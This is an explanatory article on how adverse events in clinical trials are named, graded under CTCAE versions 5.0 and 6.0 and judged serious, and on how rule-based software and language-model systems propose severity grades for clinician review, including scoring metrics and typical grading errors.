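# Automated Classification of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials and Human Review of Severity Flags

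## What an adverse event report contains and who acts on it

An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a clinical trial participant, whether or not the trial treatment caused it. Trial staff record each event, give it a standard name, grade its severity and judge what caused it. In automated classification, software does part of this work by searching laboratory results and clinical notes for adverse events and proposing a name or severity grade for each. A severity flag is a proposed grade high enough to warrant action. In human review, a clinician checks the flag against the participant's records before anyone acts on it.

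*Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of the international guideline ICH E2A, defines adverse events broadly, including abnormal laboratory findings as well as symptoms and diseases. The event has to follow the use of the drug in time, but nobody has to suspect that the drug caused it. A participant who breaks a wrist in a fall has had an adverse event, and so has one whose liver enzymes rise without any symptom. If staff recorded only the events they already blamed on the treatment, they would miss effects that nobody had foreseen.

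### From the bedside to the regulator

A hypothetical 61-year-old woman is in a trial of a new cancer immunotherapy, a drug that activates the immune system against the tumour. In her sixth week she tells the research nurse that she has cramps, mucus in her stool and five more bowel movements a day than before the trial. Her doctor admits her to hospital for two nights of observation and a colonoscopy, which shows an inflamed colon.

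Her complaint is an adverse event because it is new. If she had entered the trial with the same complaint at the same intensity, staff would have recorded it as medical history, and only a worsening would count as an adverse event.

The investigator, the clinician responsible for the trial at that hospital, then names the event. The nurse's note supports "diarrhea" and the colonoscopy supports "colitis", and the investigator picks colitis because it explains the symptoms. The next step is a severity grade, from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Cancer trials take the criteria from the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), which lists event terms with written conditions for each grade. Under colitis, abdominal pain or mucus in the stool makes grade 2. Under diarrhea, five extra stools a day would also make grade 2, but a need for hospital care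 makes grade 3. The same patient's event is therefore grade 2 if it is named colitis and grade 3 if it is named diarrhea.

The investigator also decides whether the event is "serious", a term that regulations define specifically. This event is serious because the participant spent two nights in hospital.

The report also records the investigator's judgement of what caused the event, called attribution or causality assessment. Here the possible causes are the drug, an infection, a recent course of antibiotics and the cancer itself. The National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting*, a guide for trial staff, lists five levels of attribution to the drug: unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable and definite. The investigator writes "probable" because immunotherapies are known to inflame the colon and the patient's stool tests show no infection.

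The last judgement is whether the event was expected, based on a comparison with a document, usually the investigator's brochure, in which the sponsor (the company or institution running the trial) sets out what it knows about the drug. If the brochure lists diarrhea but not colitis, her event is unexpected, because colitis is a more specific diagnosis than anything listed. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the US regulation on safety reports from trials of investigational drugs, gives a similar example, in which hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised enzymes or hepatitis. An effect that a pharmacologist would predict from the drug's class is also unexpected until the brochure lists it for this particular drug.

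Her event is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, so the investigator reports it to the sponsor immediately, without waiting for the routine data. The sponsor has 15 days to notify the regulator and every other investigator using the drug. Under the FDA guideline, the first report needs only an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an identifiable source and a qualifying event, and the details can follow. If the brochure had already listed colitis at this severity, the sponsor would ordinarily have reported her case later, with the trial's accumulated safety data.

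Attributing an event to a drug is the least precisely defined of these judgements. The FDA guideline states that no standard international vocabulary exists for degrees of causality. It treats a drug as suspect when a causal relationship "cannot be ruled out", whereas the eCFR text requires evidence to suggest one. An event that an investigator marks "possible" easily meets the guideline's threshold but may not meet the eCFR's. For some events, a single case can hardly show whether the drug was the cause. If a participant in a heart-disease trial has a heart attack, the only good evidence may be that heart attacks are more frequent in the treated group than in the control group.

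### Severe and serious

In a trial, severity means how intense an event is, while seriousness depends on its outcome. An event is serious if it causes death, puts the participant at immediate risk of death, leads to a hospital admission or prolongs one, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Doctors may also classify an important medical event as serious if it needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. An example is an allergic narrowing of the airways that emergency room staff bring under control.

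The FDA guideline uses a severe headache to illustrate the difference between severe and serious. If a headache leaves a participant unable to wash or dress himself for an afternoon, it is severe, grade 3 by the general wording of CTCAE. If it then passes while he is at home and none of the outcome tests applies, it is not serious. In contrast, the woman's colitis is moderate, but it became serious when her doctor admitted her to the hospital.

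Even a grade 4 event is not necessarily serious in the regulatory sense. CTCAE generally describes grade 4 as "life-threatening consequences", and it assigns that grade to blood cholesterol above 500 mg/dL. But the regulatory test for a life-threatening event requires immediate danger of death, which a cholesterol of 510 does not pose. Software that derives seriousness from grade, or the reverse, will therefore get some events wrong.

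How quickly a sponsor must report an event depends on whether it is serious and whether it is unexpected. An event counts as unexpected if it is more severe than the investigator's brochure describes. A wrong severity grade can therefore change what the sponsor reports to the regulator, even when everyone agrees that the event was serious.

### The grades and the names

Before the early 1980s, clinicians in cancer trials used their own terms and grading systems, which made results hard to compare. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events* dates the first common criteria to 1983. The present version keeps the five grades, each with a general meaning that the institute turns into specific conditions for each adverse event term.

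| Grade | General meaning | Diarrhea, main criteria | Colitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild or no symptoms; no treatment needed | Change in consistency or frequency | No symptoms; visible only on examination or tests |
| 2 | Moderate; minor treatment needed, or trouble with tasks such as shopping and cooking | 4 to 6 more stools a day than usual | Abdominal pain; mucus or blood in stool |
| 3 | Severe or medically significant; hospital care needed, or trouble with washing, dressing or eating | 7 or more extra stools a day; hospital care or intravenous treatment needed | Severe abdominal pain; signs of an inflamed abdominal lining |
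| 4 | Life-threatening; urgent treatment needed | Same as general meaning | Same as general meaning |
| 5 | Death | Death | Death |

A semicolon in the criteria means "or", so meeting one condition is enough for a grade, and a participant who meets conditions from several grades gets the highest. Graders can still disagree. Our participant gets grade 2 from a grader who reads only the colitis criteria, but grade 3 from one who uses the general meaning of the grades, which lists "hospital care needed" under grade 3. For fatigue, the phrase "not relieved by rest" appears in both the grade 2 and grade 3 criteria, and the National Cancer Institute instructs staff to choose grade 3, even for someone who can still look after herself. Grade 2 therefore applies only to people whose fatigue is relieved by rest but who still struggle with errands or housework.

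Other criteria depend on how the doctor treated the event. As ecancer reported in *Dermatologists and oncologists call for overhaul of widely used cancer side-effect grading* (2026), Nicholas Gulati and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York object that many skin grades are still based on the type of treatment, such as a cream, a tablet or an infusion. The same rash can then get different grades in two clinics that treat it differently. Gulati's group would instead grade by symptoms, effect on daily life and the area of skin involved.

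Regulators receive adverse events as codes from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which sorts terms into five levels. According to *CTCAE v.6* (Ness, 2025), a set of training slides for the cancer trials network SWOG, MedDRA 28.0 has 27 organ classes at the top level, 26,920 "preferred terms" that each stand for one medical concept, and 89,774 "lowest level terms" at the bottom, which include the synonyms and spelling variants that people write in practice. Every CTCAE term matches one lowest level term. The MedDRA code identifies the event but not its severity, so a report can have the right code and the wrong grade, or the reverse. If an event fits no CTCAE term, staff choose the nearest organ class, enter "Other, specify", name the event in a few words and grade it by the general meaning of each grade.

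Trials outside oncology use other scales. HIV trials in the US Division of AIDS network, for example, use NIAID's *Table for Grading the Severity of Adult and Pediatric Adverse Events* (2017). That table also has several versions, and the protocol, the trial's written plan, must specify which one applies (NIAID, *DAIDS Adverse Event Grading Tables*).

### What version 6.0 changed

The National Cancer Institute says the July 2025 revision was meant to address how to grade participants whose laboratory values were abnormal before treatment, how to describe the effects of immunotherapy, and how to sort cardiac events.

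ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, shows the baseline problem most clearly. If a participant's ALT starts below the laboratory's upper limit of normal, the grade depends on multiples of that limit. Someone with liver metastases may start above it. *CTCAE v6.0* (Dennis and Fawcett, 2026) compares the rules in versions 5.0 and 6.0. Both grade such a person against her own baseline, but version 6.0 uses much smaller steps. Version 5.0 also applied the baseline rule to anyone whose starting value was "abnormal", which taken literally included people with unusually low values, while version 6.0 limits it to people with high ones.

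Grading changed in the opposite direction for the neutrophil count, a measure of the white blood cells that fight bacterial infection. The same count is now graded one level milder.

| Laboratory result | Grade in v5.0 | Grade in v6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils 1,200 per microlitre | 2 | 1 |
| Neutrophils 900 per microlitre | 3 | 2 |
| Neutrophils 300 per microlitre | 4 | 3 |
| ALT of 240, from a baseline of 80 (upper limit of normal 55) | 1 | 3 |

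The institute gave no reason for the neutrophil change. Merz (2025), in *A paradigm shift in neutrophil adverse event grading*, suggests two. One is the Duffy null variant, common in people with African or Arabian ancestry, which lowers the number of neutrophils in the blood without raising the risk of infection. About a quarter of healthy adults with the variant met the old criteria for grade 1 or 2 toxicity before taking any drug. The other is that newer drugs lower the count in a less dangerous way. About 80% of patients taking the breast cancer drugs called CDK4/6 inhibitors have a low count as an adverse event, but fewer than 2% develop febrile neutropenia, the dangerous combination of a low count and fever. Both explanations are plausible, but they are Merz's inference. The revision also left a mismatch, since febrile neutropenia is still grade 3 once the count falls below 1,000, a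 level that is now only grade 2 on its own.

The immunotherapy additions that Ness lists include hepatitis, thyroiditis, two kinds of kidney inflammation and several specific skin conditions, all of which an overactive immune system can cause. Version 6.0 also drops the separate cardiac terms for raised troponin (a marker of heart muscle damage) and reduced ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat). A new term, left ventricular dysfunction, covers weakened pumping without symptoms, and cases with symptoms belong under heart failure. Some laboratory terms lost their upper grades. An alkaline phosphatase of 750 units per litre, about five times the upper limit of normal, is now grade 1 because that enzyme alone is a poor sign of liver damage.

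The new text has at least one gap, which can leave an ALT result without a grade. For a participant with a high baseline, ALT is grade 3 at more than two and up to four times baseline, with the added words "up to 5 x ULN", where ULN is the upper limit of normal. Dennis and Fawcett give the example of a baseline of 280, an upper limit of 55 and a new value of 840. The new value is three times baseline, which is too high for grade 2 and too low for grade 4. Grade 3 does not apply either, because both the baseline and the new value exceed five times the upper limit. Dennis and Fawcett suspect that the added words are a mistake, and they acknowledge that the example may never occur in a real trial.

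Trials will report grades under different versions of the CTCAE for years. According to the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE v6.0 Implementation FAQs* (2025), the institute's trials that began under version 5.0 will keep reporting in that version until they end, and version 7.0 is expected between 2027 and 2030. A report of "grade 3 neutropenia" is therefore incomplete without the version number, whether a person or software assigned the grade.

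### What depends on a grade, and who acts

Protocols tie treatment decisions to grades. A protocol might require the investigator to delay the next dose after a grade 2 event and stop the drug after a grade 3 event, so the choice between "colitis" and "diarrhea" could determine whether our participant stays on treatment. Grades can also affect who enters a trial, since many protocols exclude people whose neutrophil count is below 1,500.

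In early trials, severity grades help determine the dose that later participants receive. The sponsor raises the dose in steps, and the protocol defines certain events as dose-limiting toxicities, which count against raising it further. The definition often depends on grade. For instance, it may include any grade 3 event, other than a blood abnormality, that the investigator attributes to the drug. In a common design, three participants receive a given dose, three more receive the same dose if one of the first three has a dose-limiting toxicity, and the sponsor stops raising the dose once two participants at that dose have had one. With so few participants, one wrong grade can change the dose the sponsor chooses for later trials.

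Stopping rules apply the same principle to a whole trial, which might pause when the number of related grade 4 or 5 events passes a set limit. When the trial ends, the published safety table usually has one column for events of any grade and one for grade 3 and above. A neutrophil count of 900 was grade 3 or above under version 5.0 but is not under version 6.0, so the same drug can look less toxic in a newer trial. In a second article under the same title, *A paradigm shift in neutrophil adverse event grading* (December 2025), Merz advises trials that span the change to publish the numerical counts instead of the grades.

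The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the international standard for running clinical trials, sets out each party's responsibilities.

- The investigator looks after the participant, reports serious adverse events to the sponsor with an opinion on their cause, and remains responsible when other staff do the paperwork.
- The sponsor gathers reports from every site, keeps the drug's safety under review and passes on what regulators and investigators need to know.
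- The regulator reviews the protocol and the data, and may inspect the sites.
- The ethics committee, in the United States an institutional review board, approves the trial before anyone enrols, reviews it at intervals and can suspend or end its approval.
- The data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts whom the sponsor may appoint, examines the accumulating results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

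Only the investigator's team sees the patient, and everyone else works from the report. A committee looking at a table of severity grades therefore cannot easily tell if a grade is wrong.

### Scoring a grader on ten events

Studies of automated grading compare the software's answers with a reference standard, the answers human experts have agreed on. The usual measures are all calculated from counts. In this invented example, the software has to pick out events of grade 3 or higher.

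| Event | Experts' grade | Software's grade | Result for "grade 3 or higher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Correct flag |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Correct flag |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Correct flag |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Missed |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | False flag |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | False flag |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | Correctly left alone |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Correctly left alone |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | Correctly left alone |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Correctly left alone |

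Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true events that the software finds. The experts rated four events grade 3 or higher and the software flagged three of them, so sensitivity is 3/4, or 0.75. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The software raised five flags and three were correct, so precision is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. It gives missed events and false flags equal weight, although they are seldom equally bad in a safety review.

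Precision also depends on how common severe events are. Here they make up four in ten. If the same software, with the same error rates, classified 1,000 events of which 40 were severe, it would correctly flag 30 of the 40 and wrongly flag a third of the other 960, or 320. Precision would drop from 60% to about 9%, with sensitivity unchanged.

An agreement coefficient measures how far two graders agree beyond chance. It suits comparisons between people, where neither person's grades are treated as the correct ones. In the table, the experts and the software agree on whether the grade is 3 or higher for seven of the ten events. The experts call 40% of events severe and the software 50%. Two graders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both choose "severe" 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5) and both choose "not severe" 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), so they would agree on half the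 events by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The result depends on what counts as agreement. If the grades must match exactly, events 2 and 9 also count as disagreements, so raw agreement falls to five in ten and kappa to 0.29. Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses, so event 6, where the grades differ by two, lowers kappa more than event 5 does. Krippendorff's alpha can also give partial credit, and it works with more than two graders and with missing data. Alpha is 0.42 for the yes-or-no version of this table.

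## How software turns laboratory values and clinical notes into a grade

Software that proposes severity grades can compare laboratory results with the CTCAE thresholds by fixed rules, because the results are stored as numbers in database fields. Symptoms such as cramps or fatigue are mostly described in notes that doctors and nurses write, and designers now use language models to find and grade them. Thornton, Daniali and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Symptomatic Adverse Events in Pediatric Oncology*, note that symptoms are among the most common harms of cancer treatment and often interrupt it. Yet symptom data are often unreliable because someone has to extract them from free text.

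### Fixed rules for laboratory values

The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences built an early rule-based system, which Lencioni, Hutchins and colleagues (2015) describe in *An adverse event capture and management system for cancer studies*. The hospital's record system sends each laboratory result as an electronic message. The software checks whether the patient is enrolled in a trial, splits the message into fields, and passes the test name, value, unit and normal range to a grading service, which returns a grade. One test can indicate two events, each with its own MedDRA code. For example, if the normal range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.1, a result of 3.3 is hypokalemia and one of 5.3 is hyperkalemia. A doctor then reviews the grade, changes it if necessary and signs it.

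In the Arkansas system, a study nurse enters new symptoms in a structured form and a doctor completes the assessment. The form puts a red frame around any ongoing event that nobody has yet assessed at that visit, and it blocks a new entry for an event that is still open, which prevents double counting. It also takes the names of the trial drugs from the institutional review board's database, so that the doctor attributes each event to the right drug. Research staff estimated that they were reporting 75% more laboratory events than they had on paper.

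Newer tools keep the criteria in a table outside the main program, so that a new CTCAE version needs a new table and little new code. One example is admiral, an open-source package for preparing trial data for analysis. According to pharmaverse's *Lab Grading*, the package's documentation, it has separate tables for CTCAE versions 4, 5 and 6 and for the NIAID scale that HIV trials use. Grading one result takes five steps:

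1. Match the laboratory's name for the test to a CTCAE term. Each company has to write this list itself.
2. Check that the result is in the unit that the thresholds use.
3. Collect the laboratory's limits of normal and, for some tests, the participant's baseline value and a flag for whether it was low, normal or high.
4. Compare the result with each threshold in the table.
5. Write the grade, from 0 (normal) to 4, into the dataset.

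The unit check prevents software from grading a value against thresholds in a different unit. A hemoglobin of 6.0 is grade 2 in millimoles per litre but grade 3 in grams per decilitre. In pharmaverse's demonstration, the sample data record hemoglobin in millimoles per litre but the grading table uses grams per litre, so admiral produces no anemia grade.

### One ALT result under two versions

Suppose a participant's ALT was 80 units per litre before treatment and is now 240, at a laboratory whose upper limit of normal (ULN) is 40. The new value is six times the upper limit but three times her baseline. The grade depends on one of these comparisons, chosen by whether her baseline was normal. According to a CTCAE history on the Japanese training site ICRweb, version 5.0 introduced this distinction in 2017. The thresholds below come from the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE v5 Quick Reference*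 and from version 6.0, with the values for this participant, in units per litre, in brackets.

| Rule | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade for 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal baseline, v5.0 and v6.0, multiples of ULN | >1 to 3 (up to 120) | >3 to 5 (up to 200) | >5 to 20 (up to 800) | >20 | 3 |
| Abnormal baseline, v5.0, multiples of baseline | 1.5 to 3 (120 to 240) | >3 to 5 (up to 400) | >5 to 20 (up to 1,600) | >20 | 1 |
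| Raised baseline, v6.0, multiples of baseline | 1 to 1.5 (80 to 120) | >1.5 to 2 (up to 160) | >2 to 4 (up to 320) | >4 | 3 |

Her baseline was high, so the correct grade is 1 under version 5.0 and 3 under version 6.0. If the baseline flag is missing and the software applies the normal-baseline rule, it grades her two grades too high under version 5.0. Under version 6.0 the same fault would go unnoticed, because both rules give grade 3. At an ALT of 330, the fault would change the version 6.0 grade too, because the normal-baseline rule gives grade 3 and the raised-baseline rule gives grade 4.

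A value of 240 is also the highest in grade 1 under version 5.0, and 241 would be grade 2. Computers store many decimal numbers inexactly, so a result exactly on a threshold can be given the wrong grade. To avoid this, admiral rounds both numbers in each comparison to a set number of significant digits.

Version 6.0's grade 3 rule for a raised baseline also contains the stray words "up to 5 x ULN", which could limit either the baseline or the new value. Five times the upper limit is 200 here. If the words limit the baseline, her baseline of 80 qualifies and the result is grade 3, as in the table. If they limit the new value, her result of 240 is too high for grade 3 and too low for grade 4, so it gets no grade. The first reading fits the wording better, but a programmer has to pick one. On the second reading, ordinary results would fall into the gap that Dennis and Fawcett described.

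The grade also depends on which test is used as the baseline. *Adverse Event Assessments*, a manual for trial staff, explains that the tests a participant needs before joining a trial also serve as the baseline for judging toxicity later. If she had two such tests, one of 60 and one of 80, the same 240 would be grade 2 under version 5.0 with the first as baseline and grade 1 with the second, so the protocol has to specify which test to use. Under version 6.0, any value at or above a raised baseline is at least grade 1, so admiral gives her baseline sample grade 1, before she has taken any drug. Under version 5.0 the sample is grade 0. pharmaverse notes that some companies may prefer not to grade the baseline sample.

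### Criteria that need more than a number

Many laboratory criteria also include a clinical condition. Under version 6.0, a lipase (a digestive enzyme) above five times the upper limit is grade 3 without symptoms and grade 4 with them. The admiral package uses only laboratory data and cannot distinguish the two cases, so it assumes the worse one, assigns grade 4 to both, and records the assumption in a comment field. Similarly, it assigns grade 3 for low sodium wherever the laboratory criterion is the same for grades 2 and 3.

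A rule that uses only laboratory values can also assign too low a grade. In version 6.0, a platelet count of 60,000 per microlitre is grade 2, but "transfusion indicated" is enough by itself for grade 3. If a surgeon wants this patient to have a transfusion before an operation, the correct grade is 3, but the laboratory file does not show the reason. Febrile neutropenia likewise depends on a temperature reading, which is usually in a different part of the record.

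Other criteria depend on judgement even when the record is complete. CTCAE separates grade 2 from grade 3 partly by which daily activities the event limits. A form can have tick boxes for the National Cancer Institute's examples, such as managing money for grade 2 and taking medicines for grade 3, but someone still has to decide whether a participant stopped shopping because of the adverse event or had already stopped because of the cancer. The phrase "medically significant", which can also make an event grade 3, is even harder to apply because the introduction to version 6.0 defines the daily activities but not this phrase.

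"Indicated" is another difficult word. A treatment is indicated if the patient's condition calls for it, whether or not she receives it. A participant who refuses a transfusion that her doctor recommends still meets the criterion, while one who stays in hospital because she has no transport home may not meet a criterion for hospital care. Software can find a transfusion in the treatment record, but it cannot find the need for one unless somebody writes it down. Version 5.0 classed a raised level of thyroid-stimulating hormone as grade 1 if "no intervention" had been "initiated", which a program can check against prescriptions. Version 6.0 replaced "initiated" with "indicated", so the grade now requires a clinical judgment.

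For fixed rules to work on such criteria, the form would have to capture the clinician's judgement as well as the facts:

- the symptom as a change from the participant's usual state, for example five more stools a day rather than "frequent stools"
- each daily activity that the event limits, and whether the participant could do it before
- whether the doctor recommended treatment, which treatment, and whether the participant received or refused it
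- whether a hospital admission was because of this event, was longer because of it, or had another cause
- start and end dates, the date of each change in grade, and the CTCAE version

A form like this takes time to fill in, and a doctor may have already written most of the information in a note. Software that can work from the note is attractive mainly because it saves the doctor from writing that information again.

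### From a clinical note to a proposed grade

Two systems from Boston hospitals illustrate the usual design. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that grades six immune-related conditions, including colitis and hepatitis, from individual clinical notes. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework...* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches a patient's notes to determine whether they had a skin reaction to immunotherapy, but does not grade the reaction.

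Gathering the notes is difficult. The database behind a hospital's record system can hold several versions of a note, such as a template, a signed copy and a later correction, while staff see only the latest. Thornton and colleagues had to write code to select the latest version. They also found that "administered" and "given", which mean the same thing to a nurse, had different meanings in their hospital's database, so they had to check which entries showed that a child had received chemotherapy. To find notes likely to describe nausea and vomiting, they took those from the 7 days after chemotherapy. For constipation, nerve damage and mouth sores, they used the 14 days after it. They excluded notes by dietitians, pharmacists, social workers and several kinds of therapist. These filters save work, but a late reaction, or one that only a dietitian recorded, would never reach the language model.

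The next step is to find the relevant passages. Years of notes may be too much text for a model to process well at once, so Lu and colleagues remove repeated and boilerplate text, divide the rest into short passages and search them in two ways. One search looks for passages close in meaning to the question, so that "itchy red patches" can match "rash". The other looks for exact keywords, including common ways of denying a symptom, because a passage that rules out a rash is as important as one that reports it. Gallifant and colleagues avoid this search by processing each note separately, but a single note may lack the earlier laboratory results needed to determine a grade.

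As an example of the later steps, suppose the doctor of the woman with colitis writes this note: "Three days of cramps and mucus in stool, about five more stools a day than usual. Denies blood in stool. Hepatitis in 2021 after an antibiotic, resolved. Admitted for observation. Colonoscopy shows inflamed colon, likely due to immunotherapy." A system like that of Gallifant and colleagues should produce the following.

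| Step | Correct output for this note |
|---|---|
| Detect events | Colitis and hepatitis |
| Separate current from past | Colitis is current; hepatitis is past |
| Set aside denied findings | Blood in stool does not count |
| Match to grade criteria | Colitis, grade 2, because of the cramps and mucus |
| Extract attribution | Colitis attributed to immunotherapy; hepatitis not |
| Extract certainty | "Likely" becomes "probable" |
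| Attach evidence | The phrases behind each answer |

The model relies on verb tenses and expressions of time, such as "in 2021" and "resolved", to separate current events from past ones. Grading then requires deciding which findings in the note belong to the event and which grade they meet. Gallifant and colleagues illustrate the difference between these two decisions with an underactive thyroid. If the patient takes thyroid hormone, the event is at least grade 2, which is easy to determine. If the patient is also in hospital, the event is grade 3 only if the thyroid problem caused or prolonged the stay, and this may be unclear from the note. For colitis, the number of stools is often missing from the note.

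The designers also have to decide in advance which CTCAE terms belong to each condition. If the software can grade the woman's event as either colitis or diarrhea, someone must specify which grade it reports.

In this system, the attribution step extracts the clinician's opinion about the cause of the event from the note, without making a new judgement. If the note contains no opinion, the step should return none. The certainty step places the opinion on a scale from "unlikely" to "definite", using words such as "possibly" and the description of the diagnostic tests. The investigator still has to judge the cause for the trial's own report.

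### Why designers split the work among several calls

Programmers could ask a language model to do all of this in a single prompt, and the Boston team began with simple prompts. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team recorded where those prompts failed and then divided the difficult tasks among several "agents", which are separate calls to a language model, each with its own instructions. Programmers can then test each step separately and see whether a wrong grade came from missing the event, misdating it or misapplying the criteria. In *Accelerating Clinical Trials with Large Language Models and Agentic AI*, a short statement, Bitterman (2025), one of the developers, argues that language models "in isolation" cannot reach the reliability that trials require.

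A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Gallifant and colleagues run the detection and grading steps three times each and use a further model call to settle disagreements. Without the repetition, the detection score (F1) fell from 0.92 to 0.78 and the cost per note roughly halved, from about two US cents to one. This comparison supports repetition, but it does not test the division into steps, because both versions were divided. The evidence for the division is that a divided design performed best when the team compared combinations of models and designs. For detection alone, a list of 779 search terms did about as well as some of the language models, but it could not assign grades.

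Lu and colleagues use a critic instead of a vote. One call to GPT-4o, the "synthesizer", draws a conclusion from the retrieved passages, and a second call, the critic, checks it for consistency before a person sees it. The critic can catch a conclusion that contradicts the passages, such as a rash recorded as absent in the note. It is less likely to catch an error from the search, because it works from the same passages. If GPT-4o misinterprets an abbreviation in the first call, it may also do so in the second. Three runs of one model have the same weakness, since they remove random errors but can all repeat a systematic one.

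Another approach is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for the task. Khanmohammadi, Ghanem and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient CTCAE Grading for Post-Radiotherapy Toxicities Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two small language models on notes that experts had graded. Their 333 notes came from 45 men who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer and covered 12 symptoms. Training improved both models at every grade. Models this small can run on a hospital's own computers, so patient data need not leave the hospital. But experts have to grade notes for each new group of symptoms. The study's notes also contained only grades 1 to 3, so the models had no examples of a life-threatening event. When the criteria change, a team that uses prompts can replace the criteria text and test again, but a team with a fine-tuned model may first have to regrade its training notes.

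Language models may apply written criteria differently from a fixed program. *Multi-Large Language Model Orchestrated Severity Assessment of Clinical Records (MOSAIC)* (2026) compared the two using the same scoring rules for the severity of type 2 diabetes and found only moderate agreement (weighted kappa 0.43). The paper interprets the disagreement as what the language model agents' reasoning adds to fixed rules, and the agents' severity levels did separate patients by their risk of death. In a clinical trial, however, such disagreement would be a problem, because results are harder to compare when a grader departs from the common criteria, even sensibly.

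When a criterion comes down to a number, there is little reason to let a language model do the comparison. This suggests a mixed design, in which the model extracts "five more stools a day" from the note and ordinary code compares the five with the threshold. Gallifant and colleagues report in their field guide that a related approach was popular among the hospital's projects. In that approach, a language model extracts the evidence and a conventional classifier makes the decision, so the decision is easier to interpret.

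### Design choices that affect later checking

How well a person can check a grade depends largely on decisions that designers make before the trial starts, especially whether the software proposes a grade or records one. According to the field guide, the system at Mass General Brigham proposes a CTCAE grade with its reasons and sends it to a person for review and sign-off. In Arkansas, the software creates laboratory events automatically, but a doctor has to sign each one and gets an email if it is still unsigned after 24 hours. The admiral package writes grades directly into the dataset that statisticians analyse. A mistake in the table of rules or the list of test names there affects every participant with that test, so reviewers should concentrate on those two.

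A reviewer also needs to see the evidence for a grade. Both Boston systems show the passages that support each conclusion, so the reviewer can check them without rereading the entire record. This is most useful for catching false events. The field guide mentions outputs that attributed an event to immunotherapy when the note did not, and a reviewer who looks for the supporting phrase will not find one. Missed events are harder to catch this way because the software shows no passage for an event it overlooked.

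Reviewers can easily misunderstand uncertainty on such a screen. The "certainty" that Gallifant and colleagues extract is the clinician's confidence in the diagnosis, so the model may still be wrong about a "definite" event. Disagreement among the model's three runs is a better sign of its own uncertainty. If the judge settles the disagreement and passes on only the result, reviewers can't tell a two-to-one grade from a unanimous one. Designers could easily show the vote alongside the grade.

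Software should also be able to return no grade when the record does not support one. The admiral package does this when a unit does not match, or when a child is too young for the NIAID criteria on certain blood counts. In its tests, the language-model system of Gallifant and colleagues could return only grades from 0 (no event) to 5 (death), with no option for insufficient information. A colitis note without a stool count would still get a number. Withholding a grade is only useful if somebody notices and follows it up. If the missing grade appears as a blank in a safety table, a reader may assume that nothing happened.

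A supplier can change a language model without renaming it, so a hospital may get different grades for the same note in March and June. The field guide's team plans to use one fixed model version and retest it every week on notes with known correct answers. A useful log would include the model version, the prompt version, the notes the software had at the time, the proposed grade and any change the reviewer made.

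The log should also contain the CTCAE version and the original laboratory values. The National Cancer Institute has published a mapping from every term and grade in version 5.0 to version 6.0, but converting a grade sometimes requires the laboratory value too. For the participant with a baseline ALT of 80, grade 1 under version 5.0 covers every value from 120 to 240. Under version 6.0, those values fall into grades 1, 2 and 3.

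## What errors automated grading makes and what each does to a trial

Software that grades adverse events has to find, name, date and grade each event, and sometimes extract its cause. It can make an error at any of these steps. The examples below are hypothetical, and the last column gives a wrong action that could follow if nobody caught the error.

| Error | Example | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
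| Missed event | A nurse writes "can't keep anything down" and the software records no vomiting | The participant gets the next dose in full |
| Invented event | "No delirium overnight" becomes delirium | The investigator interrupts the drug for a harm that never happened |
| Wrong term | A heart attack becomes "chest pain" | The sponsor finds chest pain in the investigator's brochure and sends no urgent report |
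| Wrong episode or date | Hepatitis from week 3 gets the date of a clinic letter from week 7 | The event falls outside the period that counts for dose decisions, and the sponsor raises the dose |
| Undergrading | Numb hands stop a participant from dressing herself, but the software gives grade 2 instead of 3 | The investigator continues the drug at full dose |
| Overgrading | A participant with mild diarrhea is in hospital for a planned scan, and the software gives grade 3 instead of 1 | The investigator stops a useful drug |
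| Severity mistaken for seriousness | A moderate rash leads to a night in hospital, but the software marks it "not serious" because it is grade 2 | The sponsor misses the 15-day reporting deadline |
| Wrong attribution | The doctor blames an antibiotic for raised liver enzymes, but the software names the trial drug | The event counts against the dose |
| Wrong baseline | ALT goes from 80 before treatment to 150 and then 240, and the software compares 240 with 150, which gives grade 2 instead of 3 under CTCAE version 6.0 | The investigator continues a drug that is damaging the liver |
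| Wrong criteria version | A platelet count of 20,000 gets grade 4 from version 5.0, in a trial that uses version 6.0, where it is grade 3 | The sponsor counts a dose-limiting toxicity that the protocol does not recognise |

*Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports that models had difficulty recognising a denial of delirium, events that a summary only implied, and events that happened during the hospital stay. The paper attributes this to a shortage of examples, since its data included only six seizures in hospital. If this is right, software trained on past notes will be weakest at finding rare and unfamiliar harms, which are the most important ones to find in an early trial.

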